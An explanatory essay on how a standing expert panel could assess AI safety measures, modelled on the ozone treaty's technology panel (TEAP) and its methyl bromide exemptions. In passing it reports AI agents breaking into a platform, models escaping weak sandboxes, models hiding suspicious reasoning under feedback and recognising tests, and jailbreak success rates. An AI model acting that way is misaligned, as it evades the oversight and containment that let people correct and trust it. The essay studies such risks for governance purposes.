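# Standing expert panels that assess technical safety measures for AI systems

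## What a standing panel on AI safety measures is asked to do

A standing expert panel on AI safety measures is a permanent group of specialists who judge technical ways of making AI systems safer. A government, regulator or treaty body (the commissioning body) asks the panel whether a proposed measure works, what it costs and who can use it. The developer or research group behind the measure (the sponsor) supplies the evidence. The panel studies that evidence, publishes its judgment (the finding), and goes on to assess new measures and reopen old findings. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has had a standing expert panel since the late 1980s, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). No AI body appears to have a mandate to do all of a standing panel's work yet.

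Companies release AI models with several protective measures, but outsiders have little information for judging how well these work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, found limited evidence on how well such measures hold up in real use, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about them. On biological misuse, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to tell whether a developer's measures are effective, or how they compare with another developer's.

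### Models, risks and measures

The panel judges whether a proposed measure reduces a risk, and by how much. People discussing AI safety often confuse this question with two others. One is how dangerous a model is, which depends on what it could do with its restrictions off, such as write working attack code or coach a novice through growing a pathogen. The other is how large the risk is, which also depends on who would want to misuse the model, what else they would need, how many people have access, and how well hospitals or network operators would cope. A measure may work or fail whether the model is very capable or rather weak.

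Practitioners already keep the questions separate to some degree. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats testing protective measures as separate work from testing capabilities. Existing AI panels tend to focus on models and risks. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's scientific panel devoted its first brief to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes early work on evaluations and areas of risk.

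The panel should not decide whether the residual risk, which almost any safety measure leaves behind, is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), describes how safety-critical industries leave this decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it. The panel can report that one attack in twenty still gets through, but the risk owner, here the commissioning body or whoever the law makes responsible, decides whether that rate is acceptable. This separation will be hard to maintain. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating the risk decisions that developers take before a release, so a commissioning body will be tempted to ask the panel for a verdict on the release itself. The panel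 can instead present its findings in a form that the risk owner can use, such as the example safety case for measures against misuse in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

Judging a measure also differs from judging a scientific claim, such as an estimate of the ozone layer's thickness, because assessing a measure can change it. Edward Parson (2002), who compared environmental assessments in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), pointed out that experts who look hard for workable technical options tend to improve them, and that their colleagues in industry then adopt them.

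### The kinds of measure

The measures that may come before a panel fall into seven rough kinds.

- Training methods change the model itself, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, by rehearsing attacks until the model refuses them, or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that read what users send and what the model returns, and block what looks harmful.
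- Monitoring means watching a system in use (its users' behaviour, its written reasoning, the hardware it runs on) so that somebody can step in.
- Containment, or sandboxing, cuts an AI agent off from what it could damage, such as the internet or a computer's files.
- Inspection of a model's internals means examining the computations inside it for signs of deception or other trouble that its answers do not show.
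- Protection of model weights keeps thieves away from the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever holds them can run it without the developer's restrictions.
- Marking of AI-generated content embeds a hidden pattern, a watermark, in a text, image or recording, or attaches a record of where it came from.

A panel has to do more than list safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures against biological misuse by function but makes no claim about which combination is best, because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still a research problem. A panel also cannot approve a whole category of measures at once. Containment is a sound idea, but Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) mentions cases in which models escaped insufficiently sandboxed environments and compromised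 outside systems. Around 400 scientists responded by asking for an international body to set containment standards.

A panel has to know whether it is judging a measure by itself or as an addition to others, because developers usually use several measures in layers, a practice called defence-in-depth. If two filters each let through one harmful request in ten, together they let through one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. If the same requests get past both, the pair still lets through one in ten. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks tailored to each layer got through several layers.

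### Effectiveness, cost and availability

Effectiveness is how much a measure reduces a stated risk, compared with a stated baseline. As a fraction:

effectiveness = 1 − (harm with the measure ÷ harm under the baseline)

The word "stated" matters, because the same measure earns very different figures against different opponents. Take prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model specially written input to get around its protections. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7 per cent on each would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. A sponsor could then say truthfully that the defence stops 93 per cent of attacks, and a critic could say just as truthfully that it fails against half of all attackers who keep at it. (Real attackers learn from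 each failure, so the independence is a simplification.)

Cost is whatever people give up to have the measure: money, computing power, engineers' time, delay, and some of the system's usefulness. Lost usefulness is easy to overlook. In an example from the same 2025 update, strong coding ability is valuable to honest programmers but also helps with offensive cyber operations. A measure that removes this ability therefore takes it from honest users too. Tools for tracing how people use a model can also reduce those people's privacy. The panel should therefore report who bears the cost as well as how large it is.

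A measure is available if those who need it can obtain and use it within a stated time. An existing measure may be unavailable because one company keeps it secret, because it needs equipment or staff that others lack, or because developers can apply it only during a model's training.

A measure can do well on two of these criteria and fail the remaining one:

- Watermarks fail on effectiveness if the purpose is to catch deliberate forgers. Developers can add them now and have been fairly willing to do so, but fairly simple processing removes or degrades the mark. (They keep some value for tracing content that nobody has tampered with.)
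- Strict sandboxing fails on cost for an AI agent whose job is to send emails and buy things. The technique exists and it limits harm, but it also removes most of what the customer wanted.
- Monitoring built into chips can fail on availability. Suppose that the chips report faithfully and add little to running costs: the operator of a data centre full of older hardware still cannot use them this year.

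A single overall score could hide any of these failures, which is a good reason for a panel to report on the three criteria separately.

### What permanence adds, and what it risks

A government that relies on convening a new committee each time may not manage to convene one at all. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that government officials improvised when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public amid fears that people could get around its protections. An earlier, more careful rollout by the same company had gone well, but SecureBio attributes this to the company's choice to act responsibly, not to any durable system.

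Members of a standing panel who examined last year's filter know which attacks broke it and what its sponsor promised to fix. A standing panel's findings can also be compared over time, provided that its method stays the same. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues that without an approach to risk that can be repeated from year to year, nobody can tell whether policy is having the desired effect. The same is true of safety measures, so GovAI wants developers to report against shared benchmarks, including how often a measure blocks harmless requests.

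The need to revise assessments is probably the strongest reason to have a standing panel. A bridge inspected in March will have changed little by June, but a filter may become much less effective in that time because somebody has published a new jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's restrictions). The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for this reason, and in a separate explanation of its work it calls repeat evaluations essential for following capabilities and protections over time.

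One danger of a permanent panel is that its work becomes routine. If it runs the same tests every year, sponsors learn to pass those tests, and the results can keep looking good after they have stopped measuring much. A panel needs some fixed tests so that its findings can be compared over time, and some new ones because attackers keep inventing new methods.

The other danger is capture, because the people who best understand a measure often work for firms that will gain or lose by the finding. Parson distinguishes the crude form, in which interested parties defend the status quo and block any useful result, from a subtler bias in favour of particular technologies or firms. Both have more time to develop over years of contact. Dependence on sponsors for access has a similar effect even when every member is honest, since a panel that must return to the same few companies every year has a reason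 to stay on good terms with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the outside assessors OpenAI has brought in work within very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

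Governments can also pressure a panel. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that expert bodies lose authority and decline when nobody manages the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy over time.

### Two invented measures

Two candidate measures will serve as worked examples from here on. Both are invented, and so are all the numbers attached to them.

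The filter surrounds a chatbot already on sale, and reads every request and answer to block whatever would help somebody make a biological weapon. The example has a real counterpart. In 2025, three leading developers strengthened the protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help with such weapons. The panel can give the filter a direct test, which is a trial on the system and under the conditions it is meant for. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests. Without the filter, the chatbot gives a usable answer to 400 and refuses the rest because of its own training. With the filter, it gives a usable answer to 20. The filter's effectiveness in this trial is 1 − 20/400, or 95 per cent. A sponsor who counted from all 1,000 requests would claim 98 per cent, wrongly crediting the filter with refusals the chatbot made without it.

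If the filter also wrongly blocks one ordinary biology question in 200, a service that receives 100,000 such questions a day will wrongly refuse 500 of them daily, including some from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. For some questions, neither answering nor refusing is clearly right. A question about the weak points in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack, an example from Bengio and colleagues, could come from a civil servant or an attacker.

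A research group claims that a model trained with its method will not deceive the people who oversee it. The claim extends to a future model more capable than any that exists, so the panel cannot test it directly. The panel can only run proxy tests, in which it tests a substitute and infers how the future model would behave. Today's models are awkward substitutes, partly because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

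Bengio and colleagues describe research in which feedback on a model's written reasoning led the model to conceal suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted outputs. A method meant to remove deception might therefore only hide it better, and for a while the test results would be the same either way. The United Nations panel also leaves open whether protections designed today will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them.

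The filter and the training method need different kinds of evidence, but they pass through the same procedure. The AI Security Institute has set out five steps for developers: state what the protections must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. A panel's version starts from an outside question, adds cost and availability, and leaves the last decision to the commissioning body:

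1. The commissioning body names the measure, the risk, the baseline, the intended users and the date by which they need it.
2. The panel chooses the members who will judge the measure and records their interests.
3. The sponsor states its claim and hands over its evidence.
4. The panel establishes which parts of the claim it can test directly.
5. It judges effectiveness, from direct tests where they are possible and from proxy tests and argument where they are not.
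6. It judges cost and availability.
7. It combines its members' judgments and publishes a finding, with conditions and a level of confidence.
8. It revises the finding on a set date, or sooner if new evidence arrives.

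## A precedent: the technology panel of the ozone treaty

Governments have been asking TEAP this kind of question about industrial chemicals since the late 1980s. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans, and which destroy ozone when they break down high in the atmosphere. The parties to the Montreal Protocol (the countries that have joined it) needed to know how much of this use industry could give up, how soon and at what cost, and earlier experts had got the answers badly wrong.

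### The assessments of 1979

Scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, and by 1978 the United States had banned them in most spray cans. Gareau (2010) points out in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that the ban covered only half of American CFC use, the half that was cheapest to replace.

In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each estimated how much further the United States could cut its CFC use. Both studies used industry surveys and interviews, and the Academy's also included a few industry experts. Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25 per cent, at any price, while the Academy's figure was 50 per cent. Parson, in his article for Issues in Science and Technology, says that expert opinion varied widely, yet both studies supported the industry's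 view that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to disprove this.

Parson reported in 2002 that the treaty had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent in 15 years. The earlier studies had put the maximum possible reduction, whatever the price, far lower. The comparison is a little unfair, because those studies covered only American CFC use and could hardly have accounted for everything engineers would invent once they had to.

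### TEAP's early work

The 1987 treaty committed its parties to halving their use of CFCs. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The first panels date from 1988. According to the *Assessment Panel Overview* published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, separate technology and economics panels merged in 1990 to form TEAP.

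The organisers of the technology panel had to work quickly, with little political oversight. They soon decided that most of the knowledge they needed was inside companies, so they built the panel around the problems that companies had. Separate workgroups covered refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Each assessed technologies and changes in working practice for particular applications, so a refrigeration engineer could contribute without having a view on the whole ozone problem.

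TEAP often reported that the parties could cut ozone-depleting chemicals further and faster than people had believed. Parson found that these judgments usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. The parties did not always follow them but seldom disputed them. Critics called the panel too timid about as often as too bold.

The early record includes some misjudgments. The committee on halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals, could not agree on a full phase-out because no substitute matched them, so it proposed a 60 per cent cut through more efficient use. Gareau writes that halon production had ended by 1993, before CFC production did. Users had large stocks and cut unnecessary releases, so efficient use achieved much more than the committee had expected. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs also deplete ozone, at 2 to 10 per cent of the rate CFCs do, and one that DuPont patented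 in 1988 proved more damaging than the company had anticipated. The parties then had to plan a phase-out of the replacements.

Parson contrasts TEAP with Working Group 3 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The group adopted the IPCC's procedures for assessing climate science. Large teams, mostly from universities, research institutes and governments, wrote chapters on broad issues rather than particular industries. The drafts went through long rounds of review, and government delegates negotiated the summaries line by line. Hardly anyone from industry took part. In Parson's view, the reports were diffuse and technically uneven, and gave policymakers little useful guidance.

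However, his comparison does not isolate the effect of procedure. Companies that used CFCs faced a legal limit and wanted help meeting it, whereas in 2002 most companies could emit greenhouse gases for free. The climate group might have failed to attract good engineers even if it had copied TEAP in every detail.

### From question to decision

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the parties set out how TEAP works. The panel has about 18 to 22 members. Its technical options committees, with about 20 members each, do most of the detailed work, and their co-chairs also sit on the panel. For a short task, TEAP can set up a temporary group, which normally lasts no more than a year.

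The panel begins each piece of work at the request of the treaty's parties. TEAP (2025) lists 11 topics the parties chose for the 2026 assessment, including technical progress in replacing the controlled chemicals and the state of existing stocks. The panel may recommend how much of a chemical a country needs, but it may not recommend policy or judge the merit of a country's plans.

The committees meet without observers, but anyone may send them information and ask to be heard. They try to reach consensus and must record minority views. TEAP reviews each committee's report and can attach comments before passing it to the parties, but it cannot rewrite the conclusions. The public can comment on a published report, and the committee's co-chairs must reply.

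The parties then decide, and in one case they gave a TEAP finding legal effect in advance. C2ES (2016), a climate policy research group, describes several countries that used much of their methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting fumigant, for a single application that had no substitute. These countries were in danger of breaching the treaty. The parties told the committee that handles breaches to defer the matter until two years after TEAP found that substitutes were available.

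Delegates still depend on the panel. At a July 2025 meeting, they used its latest report to negotiate draft decisions and also discussed reorganising the panel and its committees, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

### The tests of feasibility

A country that wants to keep using a chemical after a ban takes effect has to ask the parties for an exemption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets out the parties' rules for most chemicals, including CFCs. A use is "essential" only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society" and there are "no available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for the environment and health. Asthma inhalers were the typical case.

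Under the same decision, TEAP must examine how much a country needs and for how long, ways of reducing emissions, existing stocks, and steps that would bring in alternatives sooner. It must also consider the alternatives' health effects, economic feasibility, availability and regulatory status. These factors are close to the three criteria of effectiveness, cost and availability.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* set a separate test for methyl bromide in 1997. A use is "critical" if the chemical's absence would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user cannot obtain any alternative that is feasible both technically and economically. An alternative counts only if it also suits the crops and circumstances of the request. A country has to show that it has minimised use and emissions, that existing stocks will not cover the need, and that it is trying to develop substitutes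 and get them approved.

The wording is looser than it may appear. The test for CFCs refers to the needs of society, while the test for methyl bromide refers to a market and to the individual user. The parties asked TEAP to review every part of the methyl bromide test except market disruption, which the requesting government determines for itself.

Neither decision defines "feasible", so the methyl bromide committee had to define it. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a technically feasible alternative must control pests and weeds well enough for growers to keep producing the crop to existing market standards. The committee also considers whether production would remain economically viable. It publishes the standard presumptions it uses in its assessments, and can change them only if the parties approve the change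 the year before. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/9*, it must also explain any significant change of method before making it. A country therefore knows in advance how the committee will judge its request.

### A strawberry nursery in Canada

The committee had one request to consider for 2025. Canada asked for 2.850 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate the soil of a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows strawberry runners, the young plants growers use to start new fields.

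Canada submitted its nomination early in 2024. Other countries had already replaced methyl bromide in this sector, so Canada had to explain why it could not do the same. One reason was that the provincial government, worried about groundwater, did not allow any of the main alternative fumigants. The plants could be grown in an artificial medium instead of soil, but Canada said this was difficult and expensive on a large scale.

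The committee sent Canada questions and then met in Ho Chi Minh City from 11 to 14 March. Canada's request for 2.850 tonnes was 26 per cent below the last amount the parties had approved, 3.857 tonnes for 2024, which the committee used as its baseline. Canada's accounts showed that it had used all of the 4.650 tonnes allowed for 2023 and had no stocks left. The committee recommended the full amount requested, with no minority view, and urged Canada to consider the alternative fumigants if they became feasible. It could instead have recommended a smaller amount or none, or said that it could not assess the request without more information.

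The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions* (2024) shows that the parties met in Bangkok from 28 October to 1 November 2024 and approved the 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, they also required Canada to apply the critical-use criteria when issuing permits and to report back by 1 February.

This was a thorough procedure for less than three tonnes of fumigant, and it had not always changed the amount requested. TEAP's tables show that Canada asked for exactly 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2021. A yearly review obliges a country to justify its request again, but the country can give the same answer if the local obstacles haven't changed. A national regulator eventually settled the matter. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, a June notice from Farms.com (2025), reports that Health Canada had cancelled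 the use of methyl bromide for fumigating soil before planting.

### Where it went badly

The treaty's record is weakest on methyl bromide. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and half of that went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. The parties agreed to end its use in developed countries by 2005. By 2009 they were still granting exemptions for more than 5,000 tonnes a year.

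Gareau puts much of the blame on commercial incentives. The large CFC producers could sell the substitutes, some of which brought in up to ten times as much as CFCs had. The companies that made methyl bromide had no alternative to sell. They had experts on the methyl bromide committee from the start, and they and many users fought there for a finding that no alternatives existed.

The committee's early findings show the strain. Its 1994 report was vague, but it identified less than 10 per cent of use as having no viable alternative, which implies that there was something to try for the rest. In 1995 most members thought use could be cut by 50 per cent by 2001. Of the others, some thought industry could stop altogether and some would accept a cut of only a few per cent. In 1997 the committee reported that a 75 per cent cut was possible. Industry called this a political figure, and the committee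 replied in open session that industry was defending the status quo instead of developing alternatives. By 1998 the committee's estimate had reached 95 per cent.

The United States still wanted exemptions for its growers. According to Gareau, the committee found in 2003 that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all strawberry and tomato growing, but the American government relied on studies from particular sites to argue otherwise. He also describes the committee as deeply divided, so this finding may have had less support inside it than it seems. Economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, calculated that some growers would lose market share to foreign competitors. Other economists found that society as a whole would gain from the phase-out. The two groups used different estimates of how prices and demand would respond,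 and different sources for yields and costs. They also measured different effects, since the Davis economists counted losses to particular growers and the others counted gains and losses to everyone. The parties' wording allowed a government to base its case on the losses to particular growers.

At a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003 the American delegate warned that a refusal could shatter the coalition at home that supported the treaty. The following March, as Chemistry World reported, representatives of 114 countries met in Montreal and voted to grant exemptions to 11 developed countries. TEAP's figures for the four largest applicants in 2005 are as follows, in tonnes:

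| Applicant | Requested | Approved | Reported as used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,754 | 9,553 | 7,170 |
| European Union | 5,754 | 4,393 | 2,530 |
| Israel | 1,117 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Japan | 748 | 748 | 547 |

The United States reported using a quarter less than the parties had approved. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the exemption itself. A country is supposed to qualify only if its stocks are insufficient. These figures suggest that the exemption was too generous, but they do not quite prove it. The stocks fell by about 3,000 tonnes between 2004 and 2005, so growers may also have used some of them. TEAP also points out that stocks belong to private companies, which may not make them available to the growers who need them, and that trade requires some reserve.

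TEAP's best defence is the fall in requests that followed. For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 requests for a total of about 18,700 tonnes. For 2025, they submitted one, for less than three tonnes. Where the committee judged alternatives feasible, it recommended less than a country had asked for. Developing countries had a later deadline, 2015, and had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses by then. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, the parties acknowledged the difficulty of applying a general finding to a particular farm, recognising that feasible alternatives existed for most uses, but not always in the circumstances of a given request.

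This record has some gaps. TEAP warns that a fall in requests does not prove that growers have switched, because some may be using up old stocks, and it estimates that about 1,000 tonnes may remain unreported. Fumigation for quarantine and before shipment is also exempt from the phase-out.

Governments moved at very different speeds. The European Union asked for more than half as much as the United States for 2005 and received its last exemption for 2008, while the United States received exemptions up to 2016. The US share of the total approved for developed countries rose from about 60 per cent in 2005 to 81 per cent in 2009. Both dealt with the same chemical, committee and written test. Crops and soils differ, but much of the delay seems to have come from what governments chose to request and what the others were willing to grant, which an expert finding could not overcome.

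### Was ozone an easy problem?

Some people think the treaty's success has few lessons for harder problems. When Tom Dlal marked its 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies made the chemicals in a few plants, and substitutes were easy to find. Another commenter pointed out that AI is also a concentrated industry, with only a handful of companies at the frontier.

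Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) rejects this account of the substitutes. It says that large cuts had looked impossible for ten years, that industry warned of collapse, and that companies developed most of the alternatives only when a ban became likely. Gareau agrees that the substitutes were not ready in 1987, but he stresses that the biggest producers expected to profit from them and were already closing their CFC plants by 1990.

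The substitutes were therefore not ready to use, but the people best able to develop them had good reason to try. In that sense, the ozone problem was easy for some of the chemicals, but it was hard for methyl bromide, which the same treaty and panel covered.

### What carries over to AI

The closest proposal to a "TEAP for AI" appears to be in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which suggests a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus. It names the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as a possible model, but that panel, a sister body to TEAP, studies the state of the ozone layer rather than the means of protecting it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) supports a similarly broad mandate for the UN's panel, covering the opportunities and risks of AI as a whole. Both bodies would resemble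 the IPCC more than a specialized technical committee, such as one on refrigerants.

TEAP divides its work by use, and the same approach would suit AI well. Just as TEAP had a committee on foams, an AI panel could have one on filters against biological misuse, which could get much further than a committee on "AI safety measures". AI regulators could also borrow the rule that whoever wants an exemption must make the case for it. Suppose a government required every large chatbot service to use a filter like the invented one described earlier. A company that wanted to go without would have to show that no such filter was technically and economically feasible for its service, say what else it was doing to limit the risk, and apply again the next year. The experience with methyl bromide is a reason to word the rule carefully, because many exemptions would follow if companies could decide for themselves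 what counted as a significant disruption to their business.

Other parts of TEAP's work will be harder to copy. Engineers could check whether a new solvent cleaned a circuit board, and a nursery could fumigate a trial plot and count the healthy plants. Similar trials are possible for the filter, but not for the invented training method.

TEAP also had a common measure of harm. Scientists rate each chemical by how much ozone it destroys relative to the same weight of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. Methyl bromide's 1997 rating was 0.4, so Canada's 2.85 tonnes would do about as much damage as 1.1 tonnes of CFC-11. These ratings can change (methyl bromide's had been 0.7), but they allowed the parties to compare the harm from a strawberry field with the harm from a refrigerator factory. Nobody has such a unit for comparing AI harms, such as a jailbreak that yields advice on pathogens and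 an agent that escapes its sandbox.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster than the environmental problems that treaties have dealt with, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The speed would be a particular problem for procedures like TEAP's. Canada had to apply early in 2024 for a decision that autumn about a chemical it would use in 2025. Over a similar period, an AI developer might replace the model under review.

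The most important difference may be the threat of regulation. Companies sent good engineers to TEAP because the treaty already required them to halve their use of CFCs and they expected stricter limits to follow. Parson found that where participants believed they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the reports were weak. If the body commissioning an AI panel could not require anyone to adopt a measure, companies would probably not take the panel seriously either, however well it organised its committees.

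## Choosing the mandate and the institutional home

The founders of an AI panel have to decide who may ask it questions, who pays for it, whether it can compel companies to hand over evidence, whether it advises or decides, and whether it may recommend policy. The ozone treaty settled most of this for TEAP. Governments ask the questions and make the decisions, and the panel does not recommend policy. Several expert bodies on AI already exist, and people have proposed more. Founders could have one of them assess safety measures too or start a new body, and they would face the same choices either way.

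### What the founder has to settle

A panel that chooses its own questions can examine a measure that no government has noticed, but perhaps nobody is waiting for the answer. If it answers only governments' questions, every finding has a reader, but the panel may have to withhold bad news until a government asks. One compromise is to let the commissioning body set the main programme while the panel keeps the right to reopen its own findings. If, in May, somebody publishes a way around the invented filter, the panel should be able to withdraw its figure of 95 per cent without waiting for ministers to meet.

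The question also has to be narrow enough to answer. For example, a panel could assess how far a filter reduces usable answers to dangerous biology questions, compared with relying on the chatbot's own refusals, and whether every chatbot service with more than ten million users could install it within six months. "Is the filter safe?" is too broad. The mandate should allow the panel to send back any question that doesn't specify the risk, the baseline or the deadline.

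Funding a panel is difficult because testing AI systems takes a lot of computing power, and the people who can do it earn high salaries elsewhere. Government budgets change with elections, and company funding makes the panel depend on the firms whose measures it judges. If three companies funded the panel equally and one left after an unwelcome finding, the panel would lose a third of its income, and its members would remember this when they wrote the next finding. A compulsory levy, set by a formula that the companies cannot alter, would remove most of that pressure, but it would require a law.

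The power to compel evidence matters most when a sponsor has something to hide or has been selective about what it shares. The filter's sponsor might run five trials and hand over the best one. To notice this, the panel would need the other four trials, the harmful requests that got through, and the ordinary questions that the filter blocked by mistake. The panel does not need to hold the power itself, as long as some authority will use it when the panel asks.

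A mandate that bans policy recommendations should expressly permit conditional statements about a policy's effects, or cautious members will leave them out. "The filter stopped 95 per cent of usable answers in this trial" is a finding, and "all chatbots should have the filter" is a policy recommendation. "If you require the filter from June, large services could comply and most small ones could not" falls between the two, and statements of this kind are probably the most helpful a panel could write.

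### The panels that exist

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. As the United Nations describes it, the panel has 40 members, who write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They may also write briefs on subjects of their choice and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. They synthesise and analyse existing research but may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. A secretariat of UN staff supports the work without directing it, and no UN body reviews or approves the findings. The UN's description lists the offices that supply the staff but does not include a budget.

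The European Union's Scientific Panel has a narrower job and much closer ties to legal enforcement. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 experts advise national authorities and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models). They warn the Office about systemic risks, advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and support market surveillance. The Commission sought experts in technical risk mitigation, among other fields, so some members should be well qualified to assess a safety measure such as a filter.

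The panel cannot order a company to do anything, but under Article 91 of the Act it can ask the Commission to demand information from a model's provider if the panel needs it for its work. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model and appoint panel members to do the evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to add protective measures. Somebody then has to say which measure would work, and the provider would surely also argue about cost and how soon it could comply. The EU panel could therefore end up doing much of TEAP's job without anyone having planned it.

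The *International AI Safety Report* is unusual in being a series of reports with a panel attached. The British government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the UN and the OECD, advises him on its development. Bengio and his colleagues work under published principles, which require them to explain where and why experts disagree and allow them to note dissent. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers whether measures work more fully than the other two, but it surveys families of measures and does not issue findings on individual ones. It also has the weakest claim to being permanent, because each edition needs a government's backing.

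Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one, which should help the three panels avoid contradicting each other by accident. His roles will not help them pool private evidence, however, because the EU's experts sign a declaration of confidentiality.

### The testers

Two government institutes already do the testing that a panel would need. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and the measures that protect them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models. Neither can legally require developers to provide a model, so both depend on agreements with them.

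A panel could have either institute test the filter on the 1,000 dangerous requests, then interpret the results itself. Having both institutes run the same trial would be better, because agreement between them would be hard to dismiss. Other countries could add tests that these two might miss. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute checks whether filters work in languages other than English. This matters because a filter that blocks a question in English could easily let it through in Malay.

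A panel that relies on testers may find them short of people or money when it needs them. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026). People involved in planning an industry alternative reportedly doubt that CAISI has the technical capacity and funds to test the most advanced models, though they have an obvious interest in that conclusion. A mandate should therefore let the panel commission and pay for tests from more than one institute.

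The table compares the bodies on the founder's choices. "In part" means a body may consider the point but need not report on it for each measure.

| Body | Who asks | Who pays | Power to compel evidence | Advises or decides | Recommends policy | Judges effectiveness | Judges cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly; the panel chooses its briefs | UN offices supply staff; budget not stated | None | Advises | No | In part, from existing research | No stated task |
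| EU Scientific Panel | AI Office and national authorities; the panel can issue alerts | EU, with possible fees from member states | Through the Commission | Advises | Only on applying the AI Act | In part | No stated task |
| *International AI Safety Report* | British government, with international advisers | British government | None | Advises | No | In part, by family of measure | In passing |
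| AI Security Institute (UK) | British government | British government | None; developers agree to tests | Advises | Gives technical advice | Yes, by testing | No stated task |
| CAISI (US) | US government | US government | None; developers agree to tests | Advises | Gives technical advice | In part, through model testing | No stated task |

The last column is nearly empty. Several of these bodies could assess whether a measure works, but none is asked to assess what it costs or who could obtain it. Adding those two tasks to the EU panel's mandate looks easier than building a new institution, since the panel already has a legal basis, a way to get private evidence and an authority that can act on its advice. The panel would need economists and engineers who have run large services, and its findings would not bind anyone outside the EU.

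### Hassabis's standards body and what became of it

Most of the newer proposals come from the heads of AI companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for the most advanced AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

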